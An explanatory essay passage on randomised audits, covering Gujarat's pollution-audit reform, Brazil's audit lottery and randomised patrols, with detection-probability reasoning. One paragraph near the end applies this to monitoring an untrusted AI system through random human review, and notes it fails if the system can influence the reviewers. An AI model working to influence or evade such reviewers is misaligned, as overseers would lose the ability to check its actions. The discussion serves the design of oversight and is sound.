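Six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, but many remained above the limit. A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimate. Capping the top 0.5% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those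 readings were genuine.

These results can't be attributed to random assignment alone, because every plant in the reform received the whole package and the study was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues explain why random assignment would probably have failed by itself. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements, a randomly assigned auditor still has a reason to invent them. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can bribe whichever auditor is assigned to it.

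Many audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at reformed plants than at ordinary ones. This suggests that the reform worked by changing what was profitable for these firms, not simply by giving plants more honest auditors. When accuracy bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution at reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonuses weren't randomised separately, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the increase.

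There is also tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own. Near the end of the trial, engineers began back-checking some ordinary plants. Audit firms that had recently experienced such a check then reported more accurately at other ordinary plants.

Because the checks are random, engineers need to repeat only a small share of the readings. If they independently choose each reading with a probability of 20%, an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance that the engineers will check none of the ten. If the auditor knew in advance which readings the engineers would repeat, the same number of checks would catch almost nothing.

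### Auditing towns by lottery

Between 2003 and 2015, Brazil's federal government selected municipalities by lottery and audited how they had spent federal money. IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* reports that the main study of the programme covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so the lottery picked some of them more than once.

Because towns were audited at random, researchers could fairly compare those already audited with the rest. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely.

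The 8% is the effect of having been audited, and it is little evidence of whether the lottery worked better than a predictable schedule would have. Every eligible town faced the lottery, so the threat of an audit may have restrained officials even in towns that had never been audited, and comparing towns with one another would not measure that effect.

The benefit also seems to depend on what happens after the audit. Ferrali and Kim's *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?* studied appointed officials in the same programme. It found short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, even though the audits helped remove corrupt politicians from office.

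### Random schedules and random readings

These institutions all randomise among actions they consider acceptable. A dog in the wrong terminal does no damage there, although it leaves another terminal unguarded. Rajasthan's police drew from three roads that experienced officers had chosen. ARMOR and PROTECT also calculate the probabilities from the values assigned to the targets. If those values were wrong, as in the earlier game with one guard and two targets, the programs would send patrols to the wrong places.

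AI developers could use the same approach to monitor a system they don't fully trust, for example by having humans review a random share of its actions without telling the system which ones. The experience in Gujarat suggests that this would work only if the reviewers were independent, had enough time and money, and had someone checking their work. Choosing reviewers at random would achieve nothing if the system could influence all of them.

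Adding noise to a harmful policy is a different intervention. In Gujarat, it would have meant leaving the corrupt auditors in place and randomising their *readings*. About 56% of the back-checks at ordinary plants were within the legal limit, so an auditor who declared every reading compliant would have been right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for one who flipped a coin. The coin would have flagged half of the violations but also half of the clean readings, and the regulator could not have told which were which.
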